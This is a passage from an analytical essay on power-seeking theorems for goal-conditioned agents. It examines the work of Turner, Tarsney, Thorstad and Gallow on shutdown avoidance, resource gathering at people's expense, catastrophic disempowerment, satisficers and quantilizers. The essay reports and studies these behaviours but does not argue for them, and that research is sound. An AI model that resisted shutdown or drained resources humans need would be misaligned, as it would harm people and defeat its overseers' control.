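Thorstad makes a similar point with a thought experiment. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorems favour entering it, so the supposed threat has an easy fix. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would notice how alike the sheep-counting states are and value them all about equally, but Thorstad points out that this gives up the style of counting that made shutdown look unattractive. The puzzle mostly goes away for a goal-conditioned agent, because a sheep-counting state is included in the count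 only if an operator can ask for it. But this also concedes something to the sceptic, since the count then depends on which goals somebody put in the goal space.

The sceptic is right that the theorem adds nothing to the prediction for a competent policy in a fully mapped environment. But the sceptic has also described the mechanism that the theorem is supposed to capture. Agents with different goals survive and collect keys because the routes to most of those goals require it, so we don't need to assume that the agents share an urge to do either.

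The prediction is also more useful when nobody has a full map. Turner and Tadepalli consider a player of *Montezuma's Revenge* that chooses which screen to see after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, because there are more rooms, point totals and combinations of items to carry. For a player that gets the reachable screen with the highest reward, the factor is the number of screens that require leaving divided by the number that don't, rounded down. If a goal-conditioned player accepts a target screen as its goal, we could predict, without listing the targets, that it will leave the first room for nearly all of them.

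That prediction could turn out to be false. Turner and Tadepalli note that DQN, an influential deep reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, doesn't explore well enough to train policies that leave the first room, whatever reward it gets for the items. A goal-conditioned player with the same weakness would stay inside for every target. Its frequency of leaving would be zero, and a tester would find this out by running it. This is the main advantage of counting commands. "Most goals" becomes a frequency that someone can measure and compare with a predicted value, such as 30 out of 40. (If the policy fails to follow some of its goals, the measured figure may be higher or lower.)

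Turner and colleagues also give a counterexample to show that "optimal policies tend to seek POWER" is not a tautology. One road leads to a point from which the agent can reach three endings. Another road reaches two of those endings more quickly. When rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the first road has more POWER, 3/4 against 2/3, but the second is optimal two times out of three. A competent goal-conditioned agent that received each ending as a command would take the second road, despite its lower POWER, for two of the three commands and the first road for the other.

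Tarsney replies to Gallow that even elementary results about power show what an agent would give up for it. An agent may accept some loss, or some risk of a bad outcome, to get into a stronger position. In the locked room, if the goal is cell 25, the robot's return without the key is 0 and there is no penalty for breaking down on the way, so an optimal policy will accept any detour and any risk short of certain failure to get the key. If the goal is cell 4, it will accept none. The frequency of 30 in 40 does not measure this willingness, which may matter more for safety than the frequency does.

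### Needing the key and wanting it

The competent robot takes the key for 75% of goals because those goals require it, and it never takes the key otherwise. The 75% figure is therefore not evidence of a general inclination towards keys that would still operate when the goal doesn't need one.

As with the earlier rules that ignore their goal, the total doesn't show whether the goal played any part. Here is the average number of goals for which three different robots would take the key:

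| Robot | Goals behind the door (30) | Goals in the first room (10) | All goals (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the key only when the goal needs it | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Takes the key on three runs in four, whatever the goal | 22.5 | 7.5 | 30 |
| Always takes the key, then goes to the goal | 30 | 10 | 40 |

The first two robots have the same total, though the second ignores its goal when deciding whether to take the key. The third robot has something like a standing preference for keys, but it ends up in the same cells as the first. Since f(A | g) and f(B | g) depend only on where a robot ends up, they are identical for the first and third robots, and the theorem gives the same result for both.

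A tester checking whether a robot has a standing preference for keys should therefore look at the 10 goals in the first room, where a competent robot has no use for a key. Thorstad describes an agent with such a preference, from 2022 work by Langosco di Langosco and colleagues. It had learned to open chests with keys, but in environments with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. A habit like that comes from training, and counting which goals lie behind which doors would not predict it.

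However, a robot may take an unneeded key without having such a habit. If the operator names the cell only after the robot has passed the hook, even a perfectly competent robot has a reason to take the key in case it needs it.

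## From keeping options open to gathering resources

A robot that fetches a key because its goal is behind a locked door has gained a little power, in the everyday sense. Omohundro and Bostrom were worried about something larger: machines that gather resources and get the better of people. Much of the disagreement about power-seeking theorems comes from using one word for four things:

- **Reachable outcomes:** the agent can still bring about more things.
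- **POWER:** the agent has a higher average optimal value over some distribution of goals.
- **All-purpose resources:** the agent has more money, energy or computing power.
- **Control over other agents:** the agent can get its way against people or machines with other aims.

Turner and colleagues prove results about reachable outcomes and POWER. They only conjecture that when the discount factor is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources, to the detriment of any other agents in the environment. The part about other agents concerns a question they leave open a few lines later, where they write that they do not yet formally understand if, when or why POWER-seeking policies tend to disempower others.

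Turner and colleagues show in Proposition 6.6 that if the options at one state include a copy of every option worth taking at another, the first state has at least as much POWER for most reward distributions, whatever the discount factor. But counting reachable states is a poor substitute for measuring POWER. An older measure, empowerment, comes close to such a count. In a deterministic world, it is the logarithm of the number of states an agent could observe n steps from now. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, empowerment depends on whether n is odd or even, so it does not converge as n grows, whereas POWER converges as the discount factor approaches 1.

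### When more POWER is the long way round

An agent can also do best by passing up POWER, as in the earlier counterexample of two roads. This can happen on a small map where going north takes the agent to a garden. It can stay there for good or walk on to a crossroads. Going north-east takes it straight to the crossroads, which leads to a lab and a store. The agent can't wait at the crossroads or turn back.

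With independent, uniform rewards between 0 and 1, a patient agent gets an average of 3/4 from the garden and 2/3 from the crossroads, so north has more POWER. But the lab or the store is the best ending two times out of three, and in those cases walking through the garden wastes a step.

Turner and colleagues explain the mismatch by saying that POWER depends on mean optimal value, whereas the probability of being optimal reflects something like the median. When the garden is the best ending, it beats the better of the other two by an average of 1/4 per step, forever. When it isn't, going north only delays the agent briefly. The mean includes the size of each gain or loss, so one large gain can outweigh two tiny losses, but the losses outnumber the gain if we only count goals.

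To illustrate the difference with commands, suppose each one gives a reward of 1 per step at the named place, with a discount factor of 0.99. For "garden", going north returns 99 and going north-east returns 0. For "lab" or "store", going north-east returns 98.01 and going north returns 97.03. An agent that had to choose a road before hearing its command would go north, for an average return of 97.7 against 65.3. POWER is a good guide for an agent waiting for instructions, but is less reliable once the agent has them.

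The disagreement arises because the two roads share endings. Turner and colleagues point out that it goes away at a fork whose branches lead to entirely separate endings. At such a fork, if one branch's endings include a copy of the other's, taking that branch tends both to be optimal for average reward and to seek POWER. They think such forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible.

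### Tarsney's four notions

Tarsney tries to find what is right in the claim about power without assuming a Markov decision process or rewards that add up over time. An agent moves through a finite decision tree, in which some branches depend on its choices and others on chance, until it reaches one of at least three possible outcomes. Each strategy gives a lottery, which assigns a probability to every outcome. For Tarsney, an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

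His argument also has premises about the agent. It maximises expected utility, and its utility function is a random draw that meets three conditions. Shuffling the utilities among the outcomes leaves the probabilities unchanged (symmetry). Every region of possible utility functions has some chance of containing the draw (regularity). And the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all outcomes. Tarsney then compares two situations, X and Y, in four ways:

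| Notion of power | X gives more power than Y if | How often a random agent picks X |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y offers, and others besides | More than half the time |
| Interiority | Y's lotteries all lie strictly inside the range that X offers | With probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | inclusion holds after relabelling Y's outcomes | At least half the time |
| Permuted interiority | interiority holds after relabelling Y's outcomes | More than half the time |

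In the proof for inclusion, X contains every lottery in Y plus some extra ones, so X is never worse. For some utility functions, one of the extra lotteries is strictly better than anything in Y, and it remains better if those utilities change slightly. By regularity, the agent has a positive probability of having such a utility function, so if it breaks ties at random, it picks X more than half the time.

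Interiority gives a stronger result because X extends beyond Y in every direction. Whichever lottery in Y the agent likes most, X also offers one that moves a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, so any agent that isn't indifferent between all the outcomes strictly prefers X.

Relabelling weakens the results, as one of Tarsney's examples shows. The first option gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 the probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The second offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6), so it includes a relabelled copy of the first plus an extra lottery. But an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 takes the first option, and an agent with the opposite preference takes the second. Each preference is equally likely, so the extra lottery doesn't make the second option any more likely to be chosen.

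Tarsney uses these results to support some of the usual convergent goals. A dead agent has only one lottery left, and if a living agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, the inclusion result favors survival. Free information never shrinks the range of available lotteries, since an agent can ignore what it learns. Tarsney admits that inclusion and interiority are very demanding conditions, because most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others.

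Whether each result applies to a goal-conditioned agent depends on which premise its proof uses. A finite list of commands isn't regular. Suppose the key also opens a broom cupboard that no operator can name as a goal. Unlocking it adds options but doesn't help with any command. Free extra options still can't make a competent agent worse off, but they make it better off only if some available command requires them.

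The result for interiority doesn't need regularity, because it holds for each goal separately. Suppose a worn delivery robot ends up where its operator sends it 80% of the time, and otherwise in one of its other three resting places at random. A new wheel that raises the figure to 90% helps with all four commands, even "Off". But interiority never applies in a deterministic world. A guaranteed outcome is at the edge of the range of lotteries, so it can't lie strictly inside another range. This is why the original robot, whose moves always succeed, can have a command that it fulfills best by switching off.

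### No ranking covers every choice

Tarsney proves that, under his three conditions, no complete ranking of options by power can predict the more popular option in every pair. This rules out any single score for power, including one he considers, which averages the highest probability the agent could give each possible set of outcomes.

The proof uses a choice between two kinds of influence. With four outcomes, one option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The other option lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the rest. Now compare two agents:

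- An agent that is easy to please gives three outcomes a utility of 1 and the fourth 0. Ruling out the bad outcome gives it an expected utility of 1, while raising a good one gives 5/6.
- An agent that is hard to please gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the rest 0. Ruling out a bad outcome gives it 1/3, while raising the good one gives 1/2.

A distribution that meets all three conditions can consist almost entirely of either kind of agent. So whichever option is ranked higher, the other is more popular under some permitted distribution. A ranking that avoids wrong predictions therefore has to leave this pair unranked.

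This matters much less when we know the goal space. Commands of the form "reach state s" are all hard to satisfy, so a competent agent given one always makes a particular outcome more likely. If every command were "avoid state s", the agent would always rule one out. Tarsney's negative result concerns an observer who knows almost nothing about an agent's goals, and an engineer with the list of commands knows much more. But the engineer's prediction comes from that list and depends little on a general notion of power.

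An agent's behaviour is also easier to predict when it has a good chance of getting absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No situation can be better for an expected utility maximiser, whatever its goal. Because expected utility changes smoothly with the available lotteries, almost absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney expects power to tempt most such agents unless their prospects without it are already very good or the downsides of seeking it are very large.

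For a single command, those exceptions can matter a lot. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0, and near-absolute power would let an agent carry out its command with probability 0.99. If its chance without that power is 0.1, it will accept a risk of total failure of up to almost 90% to gain the power. If its chance is already 0.9, it will accept a risk of up to about 9%. If it is certain to succeed anyway, it has no reason to take any risk, even if more power would help with every other command in its goal space. Tarsney also thinks that convergence may have little relevance to agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful individuals can't hope to come close to absolute power.

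### Resources that one region takes from another

Having more of an all-purpose resource often improves an agent's chances at many tasks, and Tarsney treats this as a case of interiority. He calls the connection tenuous because assuming that a resource helps with every possible end is quite an idealisation. Turner and colleagues' conjecture faces the same difficulty, since their theorems compare sets of outcomes but don't show that gathering resources leads to the larger set.

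An older model, which Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published in 2015, deals with resources directly. Thorstad sets it out in detail before criticising it. The model divides the universe into regions. An agent can move resources between regions, and its utility is the sum of the values it assigns to each region's state. As Thorstad explains the results, an agent that is indifferent to a region doesn't mind draining it if it loses nothing by doing so. It strictly prefers to drain the region if that achieves more than any plan that leaves the region's resources alone. Even if it cares about the region, it will drain it when the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there.

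Their toy example is a universe of bits. The agent gains a unit of energy by turning a 1 into useless disorder, and spends a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose there are five regions of 100 bits each, people live in the first, and the agent can change any number of bits at once. Suppose also that each command tells the agent to maximise the number of 1s in one named region.

In this example, resource-gathering depends on scarcity as well as on the command. If each region starts with twenty 1s and eighty 0s, a command for region 3 requires 80 units of energy. The other four regions hold exactly eighty 1s, so the agent burns them all, including those in the region where people live. The same happens for four of the five commands. If each region starts with fifty 1s instead, the agent needs only 50 units, and the other four regions can supply 200. It could achieve its goal without touching the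 people's region, but the theorems don't predict whether it will.

Thorstad doesn't find these results surprising, because we already knew that an agent with no concern for people wouldn't treat them well. Thorstad adds that designers could give the human region a large weight, and resources would then flow into it. This is a good reply when designers fix the weights once. But when an agent takes commands like these, the operator sets the weights with each command, and naming region 3 gives every other region a weight of zero.

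Designers could add a permanent weight for the people's region on top of the command, but choosing the weight isn't simple. In the scarce version, a weight of 0.5 changes nothing, because the agent loses 0.5 for each bit it burns there and gains 1 in region 3. With a weight of 2, the agent does the opposite of what the operator asked and burns the 1s in region 3 to fill the people's region. A rule against touching the people's region would work better here, and Thorstad mentions such constraints among the possible fixes.

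### Other people's power

An agent that gains power doesn't always take it from someone else. Tarsney imagines a group ordering pizza who all like the same toppings, but would defer to anyone who suggested something different. Each person then has absolute power over the pizza, and none has it at another's expense. He thinks power must be at least partly rivalrous once agents disagree and won't defer to each other, but he leaves the conditions for future work.

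Turner and colleagues cite experiments with games in which an agent's behaviour towards a human player depended on its objective. The agent became an adversary when it was set to minimise the player's empowerment and helpful when it was set to maximise it. Both objectives included the player's empowerment, so these experiments don't show what an agent does when its goal doesn't involve the human.

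Suppose that, in the locked room example, a person also needs the key. A competent robot takes the key when given any of 30 of its 40 goals, leaving the person without one. If there is a second key on the hook, the robot still takes one for the same 30 goals, but the person loses nothing. The robot's goals, policy and POWER can be the same in both cases. Whether the robot leaves someone else with fewer options depends on how many keys there are, which we can't determine from the robot's own range of outcomes.

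### From pursuit to catastrophe

Even a proof that agents gather resources at other people's expense would not prove Thorstad's Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, in which success would permanently disempower humanity. He considers two ways to argue for this claim from Turner and colleagues' theorems.

One could argue that an agent keeps the most options by taking as many resources as possible, partly so that people can't use those resources to limit its options. Thorstad replies, following Gallow, that disempowering people may also reduce the agent's options, because it leaves fewer agents to interact with. An agent can also value its options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe to keep them.

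The theorems could be read as already showing that agents seek power, but only in the sense of POWER, which measures how well placed an agent is to achieve goals. Thorstad observes that an agent could seek POWER in order to save the whales. He also thinks that shutdown avoidance doesn't help the argument, because it could explain why people would fail to stop an agent that was already disempowering them, but not why the agent would start.

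He is right that the theorems don't supply the missing step, and Turner and colleagues caution that they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power. The best reply is that the theorems can be useful without that step. Tarsney aims to defend only one premise of the larger argument, and notes that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. But on Tarsney's account, the losses an agent may accept for power are measured by its own utility function, so harm to people counts among them only if that function includes it.

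Thorstad argues that ordinary misalignment isn't enough for catastrophe, and that an agent would need something much worse, such as giving human disempowerment far too little weight. He thinks we need an argument before expecting this of sophisticated systems. Explicit single goals are an awkward case for him, because no such argument is needed when the reward gives zero weight to everything except the task. The robot arm trained with relabelling has such a reward, although it can't disempower anyone.

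The dispute is then about agents that combine great ability with a very narrow goal. Thorstad complains that theorists often describe agents wise enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to respond to reasons against doing so. One answer is that an agent may fully understand a reason even if its reward doesn't depend on that reason. Thorstad accepts that this is possible, but says it needs an argument, which the power-seeking theorems don't provide.

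### One goal at a time, or several at once

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) states the objection about multiple goals more exactly. An agent may have several final goals, and a means that serves one may damage another. For example, survival might help an agent finish its work but conflict with its goal of respecting people's preferences. To predict what the agent will do, we need to know its goals, how much each one weighs, and how it settles conflicts between them.

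The locked-room robot pursues one command at a time, so it never has to balance cell 4 against cell 25, even though its goal space can look like such a set. If its reward depends only on the current command, Thorstad's objection does not undermine the count of 30 in 40.

It applies again once designers add a standing goal. Suppose reaching the named cell is worth 1, and leaving the key on its hook is worth 2. The robot now leaves the key alone for all 40 commands, even though it fails at 30 of them. If leaving the key is worth only 0.5, the robot takes the key for 30 commands, as before. Counting cells can't distinguish these robots because they accept the same commands.

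A defender of the theorem could permute the standing goal as well, which would include robots that are rewarded for taking the key. Tarsney similarly suggests that, if we know nothing about an agent, it is no more likely to be averse to seeking power than attracted to it. That is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to this robot, whose designers have fixed the standing goal and whose operator can't reverse it.

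Thorstad allows that the argument for self-preservation would succeed if agents placed no final value on human welfare, or if their other goals could often outweigh it. He regards these as strong premises that need their own support. For a goal-conditioned agent, we can at least look for that support in the part of its reward that stays the same from one command to the next.

The table assumes a policy that carries out its commands competently.

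| Conclusion | Does it transfer to a goal-conditioned agent? | Why, or on what conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Free extra options never make the agent worse off | Yes | It can ignore them |
| An improvement in the sense of interiority helps with every command | Yes | It holds for each goal separately, but never applies in a deterministic world |
| Most commands lead to the larger set of outcomes | With conditions | The retargetability conditions hold for the available commands, and we count each command equally |
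| Extra options help with at least some commands | With conditions | An operator can give a command that needs them |
| The action with more POWER is best for most commands | With conditions | It holds at a fork whose branches lead to separate endings, if one branch's endings include a copy of the other's; it can fail when one road is a detour |
| A general ranking by power predicts the agent's choices | With conditions | It fails for some pairs of options, though a known list of commands may settle them |
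| The agent gathers resources | With conditions | The command needs more than the agent has, and no standing goal outweighs it |
| The agent gathers as many resources as it can | No | It may need only a fixed amount |
| Gaining power means disempowering others | No | It depends on whether they need the same things, which the theorems don't model |
| The agent pursues power to the point of catastrophe | No | This needs further premises about its ability and about what else its reward includes |

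## Goals that are bounded or easy to satisfy

Every command to the locked-room robot so far has named a single cell, so 39 of the 40 cells count as failure. Suppose the operator instead names ten cells, and the robot may stand in any of them. A competent robot that takes the shortest route now needs the key only if all ten cells lie behind the door. This is true for about 3.5% of the possible sets of ten cells, compared with 56% of pairs and 75% of single cells.

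So easier goals can remove most of the reason to fetch the key. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses a related hope, which it calls "limited optimization". A badly specified reward can favour bad behaviour, but finding that behaviour may take more optimization than finding what the designers wanted. An agent that optimizes less strongly might behave well even if its designers could not have detected the bad behaviour in training.

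### Four ways to ask for less

A reward is bounded if it can't exceed some maximum. Any reward function over finitely many states has a highest and a lowest value, so we can rescale it to the range from 0 to 1 by subtracting one constant and dividing by another. In a run that never ends, this doesn't change which policies are optimal, so a bound alone has no effect. The single-cell commands already have rewards of 0 and 1, and the robot still takes the key for 30 of them.

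A goal can also have an end, after which nothing the agent does affects its return. The agent then has no reason to gather resources, although it can still have one before that point. For example, a robot that only has to touch cell 25 once still needs the key to get there. If it instead receives a reward for every step it spends in cell 25, the goal has no end, and the robot has a reason to keep its battery charged.

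A threshold can be part of the goal or part of the agent's decision rule. Suppose the goal is to deliver at least 100 parcels. An agent that maximises its expected return will choose the plan with the highest chance of reaching 100, and it may collect spare vans in case some break down. If the threshold is in the decision rule instead, the agent accepts any plan with, say, at least a 95% chance of success. It then has no reason to prefer or avoid the plan with spare vans.

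Finally, designers can limit effort or time with a penalty per step, a deadline or a short planning horizon. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes short-sighted training as a way to avoid optimization over long periods without hindering performance over shorter ones. Such limits remove the reason to gather resources that take too long to become useful, but they do much less to discourage an agent from gathering resources it can get quickly.

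### Choosing among good enough outcomes

A satisficer is an agent that accepts anything above a threshold. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes one that takes the first action that exceeds the threshold, a version it traces to Herbert Simon's 1956 work, while Turner and Tadepalli analyse one that picks uniformly at random from all the outcomes that reach the threshold.

Their general theorem for rules that depend only on expected utilities covers the random version. They illustrate it with Pac-Man, using utilities of 10, 5 and 0 and a threshold of 3, so outcomes worth 10 or 5 qualify. If death is worth 0, both fruits qualify and Pac-Man is certain to survive. If death is worth 10 or 5, it qualifies along with one fruit, and Pac-Man survives half the time. Survival is therefore more likely than death under two of the six goals and equally likely under the other four.

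According to the caption to these results, two-thirds of the permutations strictly favour survival. This is correct for the maximising, minimising and Boltzmann agents in the same table, but the share for the satisficer is one-third. The theorem still holds because no goal favours death.

Changing the threshold changes the count:

| Threshold | Good enough outcomes | Goals that favour survival | Ties | Goals that favour death |
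|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | The one worth 10 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | Those worth 10 and 5 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0 | All three | 6 | 0 | 0 |

At all three thresholds, Pac-Man's chance of survival averages two-thirds over the six goals in the orbit. The rule ignores labels, so each of the three outcomes has the same average probability, and Pac-Man survives in the two that are fruit.

At a threshold of 0, the satisficer is more likely to survive than die only because there are more ways to survive. Death would also meet the threshold, so staying alive doesn't help the satisficer reach it. The instrumental convergence thesis describes a different mechanism, in which an agent survives because its goal requires it.

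The difference is large for commands that name ten cells. A robot that picks one of the ten at random ends up behind the door three times out of four on average, which requires fetching the key. A robot that takes the shortest route also succeeds every time, but it fetches the key for only 3.5% of these commands.

In Simon's version, the agent's choice depends on the order in which it considers its options. With the threshold at 3, a Pac-Man that considers death first will die under four of the six goals, while one that considers it last will never die. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem doesn't cover this rule, because the choice depends on something besides expected utility. A robot that considers short, simple plans first would usually leave the key on its hook, but mainly because of the order of its search.

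### Drawing from the best plans

Jessica Taylor, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed another kind of limited agent, the quantilizer. It is meant for cases where a utility function leaves out something the agent's operators care about, a problem that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains. For example, an agent that maximises its winnings on the stock market may do so even if that causes a crash.

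The forum post *When to use quantilization* defines a q-quantilizer as an agent that ranks the actions in a base distribution by their expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1, it draws from the best tenth. The base distribution might come from recordings of people doing the task, or give every possible plan the same probability.

Turner and Tadepalli's result for quantilizers assumes a uniform base. Suppose a quantilizer with this base and q = 0.1 chooses among the 40 cells as endings, and its command names one cell. The best tenth contains four cells. The named cell takes one place, and the other 39 all have a reward of 0, so they share the remaining three places equally. If the named cell is in the first room, the robot still ends up behind the door with probability 0.75 × 30/39, or about 58%. If the named cell is behind the door, the probability is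 about 81%. The robot is therefore more likely than not to end up behind the door under all 40 commands, while a competent maximiser goes there under 30.

A base of human-like plans breaks the symmetry that the proof needs, since swapping two plans also swaps how often people choose them. The tendency to seek power can even reverse. Suppose Pac-Man's base gives death a probability of 0.98 and each of the two fruits 0.01, and q is 0.5. Even when death has the lowest utility, the fruits fill only 0.02 of the 0.5 probability in the top half, so Pac-Man still dies 96% of the time, and death is the most likely outcome under all six goals.

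People doing a task would rarely choose such a base, but the example shows how strongly the base can constrain an agent. A quantilizer can make a plan at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the base. If people take a colleague's key in one run out of 1,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will take it in at most one run out of 100, whatever its goal. With q = 0.001, the limit is 100%, so it no longer constrains the agent.

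*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple, which is very likely safe even if we can't vouch for any particular apple. The paper also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. *When to use quantilization* assumes that teachers may forget to penalise some possible failures but should remember to penalise the mistakes they often make themselves. This assumption is plausible for a familiar task such as carrying parcels, but it helps less if the operator asks for something no person has done, because there are no demonstrations to draw from.

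Limiting the search doesn't remove the tendency either. Turner and Tadepalli also cover an agent that draws k options at random, allowing repeats, and takes the best. With k = 2, Pac-Man gets his highest-utility outcome five times in nine, and he is more likely to survive than not under four of the six goals, as he is with a maximiser. But this agent draws from all the endings, and a search that only finds nearby ones could have the opposite tendency.

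### When a tool is worth the detour

Suppose a robot has to fetch a glass. The direct route takes 3 steps and succeeds with probability 0.95. Collecting a better gripper on the way lengthens the route to 7 steps and raises the probability to 0.99. The reward is 1 on the last step if the robot succeeds and 0 if it fails.

With a discount factor of γ, the direct route has an expected return of 0.95γ³ and the route via the tool has 0.99γ⁷. The tool is worth collecting if

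γ⁴ > 0.95/0.99 ≈ 0.9596

which means that γ must be above about 0.990. At 0.98, the direct route wins by 0.894 to 0.859. At 0.999, the tool wins by 0.983 to 0.947. The boundary doesn't move if success instead earns 1 per step for ever, since this multiplies both returns by the same number.

We can also replace the discount with a penalty of c per step. The expected return is then 0.95 − 3c without the tool and 0.99 − 7c with it, so the tool is worth collecting only if c is below 0.01, one hundredth of the value of success.

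Now suppose the robot can take further precautions, such as inspecting the floor. Each takes another four steps and cuts the remaining risk of failure to a fifth:

| Precaution | Risk of failure before and after | Worth taking, without a discount, if each step costs less than | Worth taking, without a step cost, if the discount factor is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (the tool) | 5% to 1% | 0.01 | 0.9897 |
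| Second | 1% to 0.2% | 0.002 | 0.9980 |
| Third | 0.2% to 0.04% | 0.0004 | 0.9996 |

Each additional precaution brings less benefit, but the penalty for its four steps stays the same, so the robot eventually stops taking them. With a penalty of 0.001 per step, for instance, it takes the first two precautions and skips the third.

A deadline, by contrast, limits how much the robot can prepare but gives it no reason to prepare less than the limit allows. If the robot has to finish within 6 steps, the tool is useless. If it has 20 steps and no penalty for using them, it takes four precautions and arrives on step 19.

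A reliability threshold removes the need for the tool only if it is low enough. If the robot accepts any route that succeeds at least 95% of the time, it can go directly. If the operator raises the requirement to 97%, the robot needs the tool. Even at 95%, a robot that chooses at random between the direct route and nine equally good routes via different tools will collect a tool nine times out of ten.

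Gallow illustrates the general point about costs with his own case. Being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take to get it. Some people reply that costs would be much lower for a superintelligence. Gallow is sceptical because a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the agent's desires.

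His answer is weaker for a robot whose reward we know. The designers set the penalty for each step, but a more capable robot may need fewer steps, so a penalty that deters a less capable robot may not deter it. If it can collect the tool with one extra step instead of four, the tool is worth collecting at any step penalty below 0.04, four times the previous limit. A step penalty also measures only time, so the robot incurs the same penalty for taking a thousand computers in one step as for taking one.

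### Making sure of ten paperclips

The robot takes all the precautions above before it reaches its goal, but Bostrom also worries about what an agent with a modest goal would do afterwards. *Superintelligence 12*, a forum post about a chapter of his book *Superintelligence*, summarises this worry with an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once the agent appears to have made them, it always gains more by trying to become more certain that there are ten than by stopping. More computers and better sensors would help it check, so even this small goal could create an endless demand for resources.

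The argument works if the agent maximises the probability of success, can never be certain, and loses nothing by checking. The goal is to have ten paperclips, and certainty matters only as a means to that. A check raises the probability of success by the chance that it finds a mistake multiplied by the chance that the agent can then fix it. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a paperclip is missing, and the agent can always make another, the best possible check raises the probability of success by 0.0001. If success has a utility of 1, the agent will not check when checking would lose it more than 0.0001 in utility.

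Gathering more resources can also put the goal at risk. An agent with only a 0.04% chance of failure should reject any scheme with more than a 0.04% chance of ruining the result, for example by provoking people into scrapping the paperclips. An ambitious attempt to gather resources could easily be that risky, unless the agent is so powerful that nobody can interfere.

Gallow describes an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. He says it would be irrational for this agent to develop advanced technology or hoard resources first, because that would delay the milk. This is convincing about slow preparations. But taking a car, even someone else's, might speed up the delivery, so being in a hurry can also be a reason to acquire something.

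Once the milk arrives, the agent has no further delay to avoid, and the goal gives it no reason to stop checking that the milk was really delivered. "Deliver the milk within ten minutes" is safer in this respect, because after ten minutes the agent has either succeeded or failed and checking can't change the result.

In the simplest models of goal-conditioned agents, the agent has no doubt about whether it has reached its goal. The policy in a Markov decision process receives the true state as its input, so a robot whose goal is cell 4 has no uncertainty about being there once it arrives. Its probability of success is then already 1, and further checks can't raise it. The paperclip argument applies only to agents with imperfect sensors, which include any robot outside a simulation.

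The argument is a good reason not to rely on a small target alone, but it doesn't show that an agent with a small target will gather resources without limit. If more checking would neither improve nor worsen the outcome, stopping and continuing are equally good, and the goal doesn't determine which the agent will do.

### What settles a tie

A trained network is not given a rule for breaking ties, though mathematicians can stipulate one. For example, one of the rules that Turner and Tadepalli cover chooses uniformly at random among the best outcomes.

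Many agents estimate the value of each action and take the one with the highest estimate. Even if two actions are equally good, their estimates will rarely be identical, so a small error left over from training will make the agent pick the same one every time. Errors can also determine the choice when two actions are almost equally good. In the glass example with a discount factor of 0.99, the expected returns are 0.9227 with the tool and 0.9218 without it. If the network's estimates are off by 0.01, we can't predict from the true returns which route it will take.

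Other methods adjust the policy directly according to the rewards it earns. If two routes earn the same reward, the choice between them depends on the network's initial weights, which route it happened to find first, and what it learned in other situations. A training method's tendency to produce some behaviours rather than others regardless of reward is called its inductive bias. Turner and Tadepalli expect this bias to produce players of *Montezuma's Revenge* that don't leave the first room if every outcome has the same reward, whereas a player that chose its final screen at random would almost always leave.

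A goal-conditioned agent has another possible source of bias, since it uses the same weights for every command. If the locked-room robot isn't penalised for detours, taking the key and leaving it are equally good when its goal is one of the ten cells in the first room. But the robot has also practised 30 commands that need the key, and this could make it more likely to take the key for the other ten. We would need experiments to find out whether this outweighs a bias towards staying near the start.

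Designers can remove this tie by penalizing each step, as the common training reward of −1 per step does. Fetching the key is then strictly worse for every cell in the first room. The penalty has to be large enough to affect what the robot learns, though. If the detour takes four steps and the penalty is 0.0001 per step, the robot loses only 0.0004 in reward by taking a key it doesn't need, which is well within the error of many value estimates.

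## How the choice of goals sets the tendency

The locked-room robot takes the key for 30 of its 40 commands partly because its designers let operators name cells behind the door. Designers fix the goal space, and operators decide how often to give the robot each goal in it. Either group can change how often the robot takes the key without changing its weights.

Suppose the designer keeps all ten cells in the first room as goals but only five behind the door. Retargetability from the first room to the second requires a separate goal behind the door for each of the ten, so it now fails even with n = 1. It holds in the other direction with n = 2, because we can match each of the five goals behind the door with two in the first room. The robot, door and key are unchanged, but the robot now leaves the key on its hook under most commands.

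### Which permutations a goal space allows

Turner and Tadepalli handle limited goal spaces by counting only the part of an orbit within the set of allowed goals. How much of the orbit remains depends on the kind of goal.

Goals are easy to swap when they are target positions. We can divide a robot arm's workspace into small cells of equal size and swap any cell with any other. If the arm accepts every position in its workspace, each swap gives another valid command. If three-quarters of the workspace lies behind a barrier, then three-quarters of the commands have targets behind it.

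Goals that specify an arrangement of objects are harder to analyse. Suppose a robot has a red, a green and a blue block, and each command asks for a row or a tower with the colours in a particular order. Swapping red and blue in a command gives another valid command, but it never turns a row into a tower. If the robot needs a stool to build towers, we can't use colour swaps to work out how often it will fetch the stool. We have to swap rows for towers, which works only if the designer allows both. There are then six possible rows and six possible towers, so half the commands require the stool and there is no tendency towards fetching it.

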